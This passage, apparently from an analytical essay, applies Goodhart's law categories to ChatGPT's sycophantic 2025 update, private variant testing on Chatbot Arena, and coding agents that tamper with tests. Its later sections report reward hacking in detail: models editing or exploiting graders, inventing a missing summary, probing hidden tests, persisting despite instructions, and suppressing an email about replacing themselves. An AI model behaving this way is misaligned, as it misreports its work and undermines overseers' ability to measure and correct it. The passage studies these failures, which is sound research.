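The adversarial label doesn't fit the users or the model well. Users may have wanted pleasant answers, but nothing suggests that they rated answers in order to make ChatGPT more flattering. Training made flattery more likely because flattery earned reward. This could happen without the model having a goal or knowing how OpenAI used the ratings.

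A better argument for the label treats OpenAI's leadership as the regulator and its product staff as agents who wanted more people to use ChatGPT. The label would then fit only if the staff knew that users' approval overstated how much HH helped them, and exploited this to get it released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the performance figures outweighed the testers' objections, but not that anyone who favoured the launch believed the figures were misleading. OpenAI describes an honest misjudgement, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

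### Several signals at once

Manheim and Garrabrant define their categories for a single proxy, but OpenAI trained on a weighted combination of signals and changed several things together. An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose that each extra unit of flattery lowers the primary signal by 1 and raises the ratings signal by 2. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, an extra unit of flattery changes the total reward by

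2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training discourages flattery when w is below one third and encourages it when w is higher. Suppose w starts at 0.15 and each of three changes adds 0.08.

| Changes adopted | Weight on ratings | Reward for an extra unit of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Any one | 0.23 | −0.31 |
| Any two | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| All three | 0.39 | +0.17 |

Testing the three changes separately or in pairs would find nothing wrong. Dropping any one of them would prevent the failure, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

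None of the four categories describes this well. They take the measure U as given and explain why pressure on it stops producing the goal V. In the example, the pressure and each signal's relation to helpfulness stay the same, but the regulator changes the formula for U. The 2018 version of causal Goodhart comes closest because the regulator's own action causes the damage. But that action changes the world, as when building windmills changes the wind, and OpenAI changed its measure instead.

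If U is the ratings alone, the failure looks causal, because flattery raised them without making the answers better. If U is the total reward, we first need to explain why it stopped penalizing flattery. OpenAI could have investigated this by retraining the final model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but its accounts include no such results. The rollback removed every change at once, so it could show that the update was at fault but not which part.

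Memory complicates the sorting further, because it can increase sycophancy without any change to the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 already trained models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Training may have made the models susceptible, but adding the profile did not optimize them against a proxy. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

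### How sycophantic deployed models are

The same Meta study provides some of the most recent figures, from a test of 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, each labeled for whether the user's claim deserves it. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the 14 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 examples. These rates do not describe ordinary conversations, because the users were invented and the messages were designed to provoke sycophancy.

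Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other harmful conduct.

These figures cannot be combined into one rate of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that researchers define the term differently and rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. Small changes in the test also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 audit of one benchmark, cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues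 in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Comparisons between models on the same test are therefore more informative than the rates.

### The repair

OpenAI's remedies overlap only partly with those that follow from the labels.

| Label | Remedy that follows from it | Closest step OpenAI took or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Discount the score and find a second measure | Give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction |
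| Extremal | Reduce the pressure | Restore the earlier version |
| Causal | Check that raising approval also raises help | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret | None |

OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This changes who can stop a release, a fix that nobody would infer from any of the four labels.

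Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

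The results from real traffic are better evidence than those from a fixed test, because a model can do well on the test without improving as much elsewhere. But the sycophancy score is also a proxy, and training against it may remove only the flattery that the grader recognizes. As with penalties for length, training could then increase some other feature that people like.

OpenAI hardly needed the causal label to think of testing for flattery before launch. The label might have pointed to the fault sooner, because it prompts the question of how approval could rise without the model becoming more helpful, and flattery is an obvious answer. But OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was working on tests for it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In April, OpenAI still lacked a finished test and a rule that allowed a bad result to stop the launch.

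The pressure to increase use continued after the repair. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

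## Private testing on a chatbot leaderboard

OpenAI chose its flattering update from a handful of candidates it had tested on its own users. Companies can make a similar selection on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. They can enter many unreleased models under codenames, learn how each one scores, and release only the best. Researchers criticized this practice in spring 2025, soon after a separate dispute over Llama 4, a family of models from Meta.

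The research group LMSYS and a laboratory at UC Berkeley launched the site in 2023. The organization that runs it later renamed itself LMArena and is now called Arena.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site uses the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each language model a strength π, and the probability that model i beats model j is

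π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The site finds the strengths that best explain all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

These ratings contain sampling error. If a model gets n votes against evenly matched opponents, and we ignore ties, the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Published margins are consistent with this formula. In mid-November 2026, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the formula gives a 95% margin of 10.4.

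The rating is the proxy, U. We can take the goal, V, to be the released model's usefulness to its users, since LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes the site's mission as evaluation grounded in real-world uses.

### The audit

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

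To find private tests, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify themselves. LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, quotes LMArena as confirming that it helped Meta with testing before the release.

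The audit called this an unstated policy, which is only partly right. In rules first published in March 2024, LMSYS (2024) said that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, and that it would share the results privately and then remove the model. LMSYS did not say in those rules that a company could test many variants of one model at once. LMArena says that any developer could do so if there was capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew about the option.

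They also ran two tests of their own on the site, using models from Cohere's Aya-Vision family.

| Models entered | Lower rating | Higher rating | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter model | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two variants of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, which is consistent with that. But a company benefits from noise if it can enter the same model twice and keep the higher rating. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation.

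### The best of 27

Suppose that a company enters N equally good variants, and that each rating equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The highest rating exceeds the true value, on average, by s times

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density for one variant's error, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that all the other errors are smaller. We multiply by N because any of the variants could come top. For N = 27 the expression equals 2.00, so the best rating is too high by two standard errors. The table converts this into points for different numbers of votes per variant.

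| Variants | Excess in standard errors | 1,000 votes | 3,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

LMArena's own estimate of the effect is around 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14.

An excess of 13 points would hardly matter to a user, because it raises the expected share of wins only from 50% to 51.9%. It matters more to a company's rank. In the November 2026 ranking, 13 more points would have moved the model in 20th place, which had 1487 points, up to 9th.

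If the variants really differ, selection also finds a better model. Let the true ratings vary with standard deviation t. The observed ratings then have standard deviation √(t² + s²), and the highest of 27 is on average about two of these standard deviations above the mean. As in the basic regressional model, a share t² / (t² + s²) of this lead is real, which leaves an excess of 2s² / √(t² + s²). The next table uses s = 6.

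| Spread of true ratings, t | Lead of the top rating over the average | Real part | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 20 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 18 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 3.8 |

So a company with varied candidates gains more from private testing than one with identical candidates, and less of its gain is false.

This explains much of the disagreement about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the strategy and reported that testing 20 variants raises the best rating by about 50 points. Elsewhere they report a rise of about 100 points for 10 variants. These figures imply spreads of about 27 and 65 points, much larger than the error after 3,000 votes. LMArena complained that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. The complaint is fair if the simulation is meant to measure noise. With a total spread of 27 and a standard error of 6, about 47 of the 50 points would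 be a real difference between variants. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

"Real" here means only that new voters would prefer the same variant again. If the variants differ mainly in how their answers look, the one voters like best may not be the most useful.

### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of a model called Maverick had scored 1417 points on the leaderboard. That score put it second. But the version that developers could download was different. When LMArena added that version to the site, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

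LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reposted, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) found that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it experiments with all kinds of versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model correctly.

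Regressional error cannot explain this case. More votes would have made the experimental version's rating more precise, but the rating would still have applied to a model that Meta had not released.

The experimental version's high rating needs a separate explanation. If formatting and emoticons attract votes without making an answer more useful, the failure is causal in the 2017 sense. If some formatting helps readers but Meta's tuning added more than helps, the failure is extremal. The published battles cannot distinguish these cases because they record votes, not usefulness, but a test like the one for long answers could.

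The site already had a partial correction for style. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which takes account of an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log odds that A beats B = skill of A − skill of B + c × (style of A − style of B)

The regression estimates c from all the votes. If heavier formatting adds 30 points to a model's rating, for example, the correction lowers a rating of 1400 to 1370. Arena reports that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models after this correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Claude's rise fits the experience of a critic in The Decoder, who found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday use although it ranked much lower on the site.

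Like corrections for length in reward models, style control may remove some real merit along with the style. It also adjusts only for the features on its list, which in August 2024 did not include emoticons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site stopped applying style control by default to models that search the web, because style affected votes differently on search tasks.

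Voters on this site favor long, formatted answers, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found strong preferences for both on a rival leaderboard.

### Unequal access to voters' prompts

Private tests also give a company more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

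LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that the audit had left out Llama and Google's Gemma. The audit had counted both as open-weight models, and its figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena had compared its figure for all open models with the audit's figure for fully open-source models alone.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, where another language model judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also used MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

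| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result does not measure a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but this is weaker support than it seems, because a correlation across models may not hold when training on Arena data pushes up the ArenaHard score.

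The gain resembles what a student gets from practising on old exam papers. The researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's. But it has also learned what visitors to the leaderboard ask. If other users ask similar things, part of the gain is a real improvement, but the experiment did not measure how much.

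### One event with two labels

Two companies could each test 27 equally good variants, collect 3,000 votes on each variant, and release the one that scores highest. One company wants to release the best product and trusts the votes to identify it. The other knows that the variants are equally good and wants a high rank to advertise. Both published ratings would be about 13 points too high, because the inflation depends on the number of variants and the size of the error, not on motive.

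The site lists only publicly available models, so the other 26 scores stay private without the innocent company having to hide them.

The mechanism is therefore regressional in both cases, which explains why the rating is too high. In the strategic case the failure is also adversarial, which explains why the company kept selecting on the rating. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest subtype is the non-causal cobra effect, because the company only selects among finished variants. The company is the agent, and the site and the readers who rely on its rankings are the regulator.

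The second label matters because the two companies would act differently. The innocent company wants more votes per variant, because a more accurate rating helps it choose. The strategic company does better with fewer, since its expected excess is 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. If readers used the number of variants to discount its rating, the strategic company would also have a reason to understate that number, while the innocent company would lose nothing it valued by reporting it honestly.

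Meta's conduct does not clearly match that of either company. Meta advertised its rating, so it knew that readers would care about it. But the scores of its 27 variants are not public, and neither is how many of them were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard. Some may have been models of different sizes. The calculation assumes 27 interchangeable variants, so its result may differ from the actual excess in the 1417 points that Meta reported.

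### Which repairs followed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena instead proposed collecting new votes after a model's release. Neither side used the four Goodhart categories, but their remedies fall into similar groups.

| Failure | Label | Repair | Position in autumn 2026 |
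|---|---|---|---|
| The best of several noisy ratings is too high | Regressional | Fresh votes after release | In the rules since September 2025 |
| Style wins votes without adding usefulness | Causal or extremal | Style control | In use since 2024, with exceptions |
| Companies choose which scores readers see | Adversarial | Publish all scores or limit variants | Not in the rules |
| The tested model differs from the released one | Adversarial | Written confirmation that they are identical | Required for models listed before public release |

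Fresh votes are the best remedy for noise, because their errors had no influence on which variant the company chose. They remove the whole excess, and the site's operators don't need to know how many variants the company tested. A limit of three variants would still leave an excess of 0.85 standard errors.

But this works immediately only if the site discards the old votes. Suppose each of 27 variants got 2,000 votes before release, which makes the winner's rating about 16 points too high. If the site adds 2,000 new votes and weights all votes equally, the rating is still about 8 points too high, and after 18,000 new votes it is about 1.6 points too high.

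LMArena originally planned to mark ratings as provisional only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule that LMArena (2025) adopted in September covers every model that a company tested anonymously before release. Such a model's rating is preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, but LMArena does not define "enough" in the rule or state whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. LMArena can exclude old votes, since in July 2026 it recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on several leaderboards using only votes from that month on.

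Fresh votes cannot correct for style, because new voters probably share the tastes of the old ones. They also don't remove the advantage a company gains by trying 27 variants on real voters when a competitor tried one. Limiting the number of variants would reduce that advantage but also make it harder for companies to find models that people really prefer.

The rules moved the other way on this point. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025, explicitly allowed every company to test multiple variants. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this within the site's capacity and gives no maximum. Arena also still shares the results privately. Equal access reasonably answers the complaint about favouritism, but if every company tests 27 variants, every published rating starts out too high.

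The dispute over Llama 4 led to a stricter rule on matching listed models to released ones. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a company have a model listed up to two weeks before its public release if the company confirms in writing that the public will get the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. A company also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so it can't withdraw when the early votes look bad.

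Some of the faults the audit found had nothing to do with pressure on the rating. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from battles without any announcement. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that leaves keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts, even though it might do better on the new one. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranks of all four. This would happen even if no company cared about its rank, so none of the Goodhart labels applies. The site has since begun to publish a list of retired models and to give more weight to battles between models that rarely meet.

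The adversarial label also makes the regulator's own interests relevant. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. Companies that pay for its services would not welcome the publication of every private score, so LMArena has a financial reason to prefer repairs that its customers can accept. There is no evidence that this affected the ratings or the rules.

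## Coding agents that tamper with their tests

On the leaderboard, people decided which models to enter and which scores to publish, but a coding agent can raise its own score. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs over many steps. Developers usually check its work with automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. The goal, V, is code that does what the developer asked for, and the proxy, U, is the test result. If the agent has access to the tests or the program that scores them, it can raise U without writing that code.

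Evaluators call test tampering "reward hacking" or "cheating". They agree fairly well on what these terms cover, but researchers have classed the behaviour as both causal and adversarial Goodhart.

### What METR found in 2025

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that some models were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks. Many of its results concern o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On a task scored by speed, for example, o3 interfered with how the scoring program measured time.

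METR tested models on HCAST, a large set made up mostly of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering. o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench but in fewer than 1% on HCAST. METR thought this was probably because models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. For example, the goal in RE-Bench is to get the highest score possible, which may encourage a model to keep looking for ways to raise its score.

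METR asked o3 ten times whether such an approach matched what the user intended, and o3 answered no each time. METR also tried changing the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
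| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The rate was highest when the prompt asked for only intended methods to be used, but this may be chance. If METR ran each prompt 20 times, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs. The more reliable finding is that no prompt brought the rate near zero.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to judge after each run whether the model had cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this work by building tasks that a model can pass only by breaking its instructions. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. Suppose the description implies that a function should return 4 for a certain input. A test in the "one-off" version expects 5, while the "conflicting" version has one test that expects 4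 and another that expects 5.

They made both versions of 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 repair tasks from real software projects. They dropped any repair task whose original correct solution still passed the altered tests.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the puzzles with conflicting tests. All four forbade changing the tests, and the loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. No model could honestly do both, so one that gamed the tests was at least obeying one of those two instructions. When the researchers removed the request to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still gamed them in more than 85% of cases.

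The strictest prompt told the model that if a test contradicted the description, it should stop and explain the error rather than shape its code to pass. This cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's to 33%. Results on the original puzzles did not differ significantly between prompts.

A similar strict prompt worked much less well on the repair tasks, where the models also had more tools. With it, GPT-5 gamed 54% of the tasks with conflicting tests and 76% of those with a single altered test. Loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's rate on tasks with conflicting tests only to 66%, and raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 50% to 55%.

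Other changes to the repair tasks had larger effects. The table compares them with the remedies that follow from the Goodhart labels.

| Change | Effect on gaming | Remedy it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Successful gaming falls to nearly zero | Keep the proxy secret (adversarial) |
| Let the model read the tests but not change them | Editing the tests stops working, but other methods remain | Close one route to the proxy (causal) |
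| Let the model stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Reduce the pressure (extremal) |
| Allow one submission instead of several | The average across models falls from 38% to 33% | Reduce the pressure (extremal) |

Hiding the tests worked best, although it also made models worse at the original tasks. This supports METR's explanation for the difference between RE-Bench and HCAST, but it doesn't prove that the models were adversaries, because a model that has only learned a bad habit also can't match a wrong answer it has never seen. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models.

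*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models on more kinds of work. In one of its eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty. The model can read the program that will check its work, which checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the program checked nothing else and made up a summary of the missing article.

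Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where the model records sales and can log invalid ones to reach a quota, but it fell much less on programming puzzles with a wrong test. They add that developers rarely know every exploit in advance, so instructions this specific would probably help less in real use.

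### The case for each label

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar classed reward tampering as causal Goodhart. In their account, the goal affects the proxy, as when working code makes the tests pass, but something else affects the proxy too. Tampering means changing that other thing, which could be the formula for the reward, the human feedback a system learns from, or the system's sensors. In one example, an agent is supposed to deliver diamonds, but it can raise its reward without delivering more of them by changing the reward function so that rocks count.

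Gao and colleagues used the adversarial label for cases where the model in training "actively manipulates the proxy." They warned that their curves for answer quality might no longer hold once models became capable of this. Their definition doesn't mention what the model knows or wants, so a coding agent that rewrites a test would count as adversarial based only on what it did.

The 2018 paper allows both labels. Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect a form of causal Goodhart but list it under the adversarial category. They write the agent's motive, once the regulator has added an incentive, as

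agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

Krakovna and Kumar describe how the score separated from the goal, while Gao and his co-authors describe who separated them. The two descriptions are compatible, as they were for teachers who altered answer sheets. Everyone can accept that the mechanism is causal, but it remains unclear whether a language model is the kind of agent that the adversarial label requires.

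This is harder to settle for a model than for a teacher because the formula includes an old goal. A teacher wanted to keep her job before anyone offered a bonus for test scores, but it isn't clear what a language model's "old goal" would be. If training has only given the model a habit of producing whatever passes, only the developer has a goal. The developer used training to raise U in a way that didn't raise V, so the case is only causal. If training has produced a system that pursues the score, the formula still works with an old goal of zero, and the case is a cobra effect.

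### Evidence of a goal

A system that pursues a score should find a new route when somebody blocks the old one. In the repair tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of exploit, each in more than 14% of their successful attempts. Only one kind involved editing the tests. The other three followed the rule against doing so but broke the spirit of the instructions. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder relied on editing the tests more than 79% of the time. Rogero also reports that when Qwen's developers blocked some ways of reaching a code-hosting site, their agents tried other commands.

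This flexibility could come from a goal or from training that rewarded many different tricks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which may reflect how much of the training involved code. The researchers could not tell how much of the gaming had spread from exploits rewarded in training and how much came from the style of reasoning that such training encourages.

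A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried this with o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. According to Rogero, they fine-tuned the model on assumptions about what users, developers and the grader prefer, then observed its behaviour when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training went on. A habit tied to particular tests would not easily explain this, since the model had to use information about the grader.

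Rogero also reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

Even the strongest of this evidence suggests only that models pursue the score itself. It doesn't show that they pursue it as a means to another goal, the way a teacher might raise test scores to keep her job. The cobra effect requires only that the agent pursue the score, because the regulator's metric can be the agent's entire goal. Garrabrant's original adversarial model fits less well because its agent uses U to serve a separate goal W.

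### Evidence of knowledge

The adversarial definition also requires the agent to know that the regulator relies on U as a stand-in for V. o3's ten answers to METR are good evidence that it could tell an exploit from an intended solution when asked, but weaker evidence about what happened during the run. A model, like a person, may recognize a fault in finished work without having considered it earlier, and being asked is a hint that something may be wrong.

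Records of a model's reasoning give more direct evidence of its intent. Some of OpenAI's models wrote during training that they would "fudge" a result or look for the simplest "hack". But Rogero also quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes in his benchmark included an explicit rationale. Thaman took this to mean that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A stated rationale could be an excuse or a sincere mistake.

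Zhong and colleagues found a case where they couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 had invented a justification or misunderstood the task. The model had to make a program stop using some outdated settings, but an altered test required the program to prefer them. Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the outdated settings and explained that this kept the program compatible with older versions. Another model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation.

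An agent's knowledge of the designer's intent also depends on how clearly the designer has expressed it. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% suggests that in the puzzles it often lacked a clear instruction about what to do with a faulty test, or gave too little weight to the instructions it had. It could follow a clear one. Its behavior on the puzzles therefore looks more like a result of poor instructions than an attempt to work against the designer. The 54% rate on repair tasks under a similar prompt is harder to explain this way.

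### Persistence after an instruction to stop

Persistence is the easiest of the three to measure, and the results vary with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. In METR's 2025 tests, at least 70% of runs involved reward hacking with every prompt tested. GPT-5 nearly stopped reward hacking on one set of tasks but continued in more than half of another set.

Persistence doesn't distinguish a habit from a goal, because a strongly trained habit can survive an instruction to stop, and an agent with its own goal may stop as soon as it predicts that somebody will check. An employee who stops padding his expenses when his manager objects was still exploiting the system before then, and the objection doesn't change his character. Persistence is more useful as a measure of how well instructions control a model.

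Of the three criteria, a response to information about the grader seems the best way to tell whether the adversarial label adds anything. It separates a model that repeats a trick from one that adjusts to whatever the regulator measures. On Rogero's account of the experiment, o3 partly meets this criterion. That doesn't show that every coding agent does, or that every exploit is adversarial.

### Leaving goals out

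Many evaluators avoid the question of what the model intended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores well on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. METR (2026) defines cheating on its tasks as improving the result without solving the task as expected, either by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task disallows. Both definitions depend on what people intended.

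This definition lets two evaluators agree that a model altered a test even if they disagree about whether it has goals. It also covers simple systems, such as a program in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. Few people would call that program an adversary, and its designers could repair the scoring without deciding what goals it had, if any. Talk of goals can also make evaluators too confident, because a word such as "cheat" makes the behaviour sound deliberate before anyone has tested whether it is.

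Leaving goals out entirely is difficult. In another setting from the 2026 study, a model decides which emails its user should read. One email recommends replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model's own role, and a comparison email recommends replacing a different assistant. The researchers count it as gaming if the model suppresses the first email more often than the second, reasoning that a model that cares about its rating would hide the competition. The difference in rates measures the model's behaviour, and the idea that the model cares about its rating is an interpretation of that difference.

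Counting only a model's exploits can also miss differences that affect its later behaviour. Rogero describes research at Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced these effects. The exploits were of the same kind with or without permission, but the models apparently generalised from them differently. Nobody understands well why this works, and later research found gaps in the protection.

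A reasonable compromise is to first record what the model did and how that affected the score, then check whether it behaves differently depending on what it believes about the grader or about who is watching. These checks can justify the adversarial label without settling whether a language model wants anything.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Under its standard setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In some runs, the model put exploits in its early submissions to learn about hidden tests.

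| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. The highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

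To see how one set of runs can produce such different results, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks.

| Task length | Honest solutions | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success if cheating fails | Success if cheating is left out | Success if cheating counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
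| 128 hours | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | No data | 100% |

The time horizon, the task length at which success falls to 50%, is 8 hours if cheating runs count as failures and somewhere around 20 hours if they are left out. If they count as successes, the success rate never falls to 50%, and the time horizon lies beyond the longest task. The 128-hour task also shows why METR's middle estimate is so uncertain, since leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

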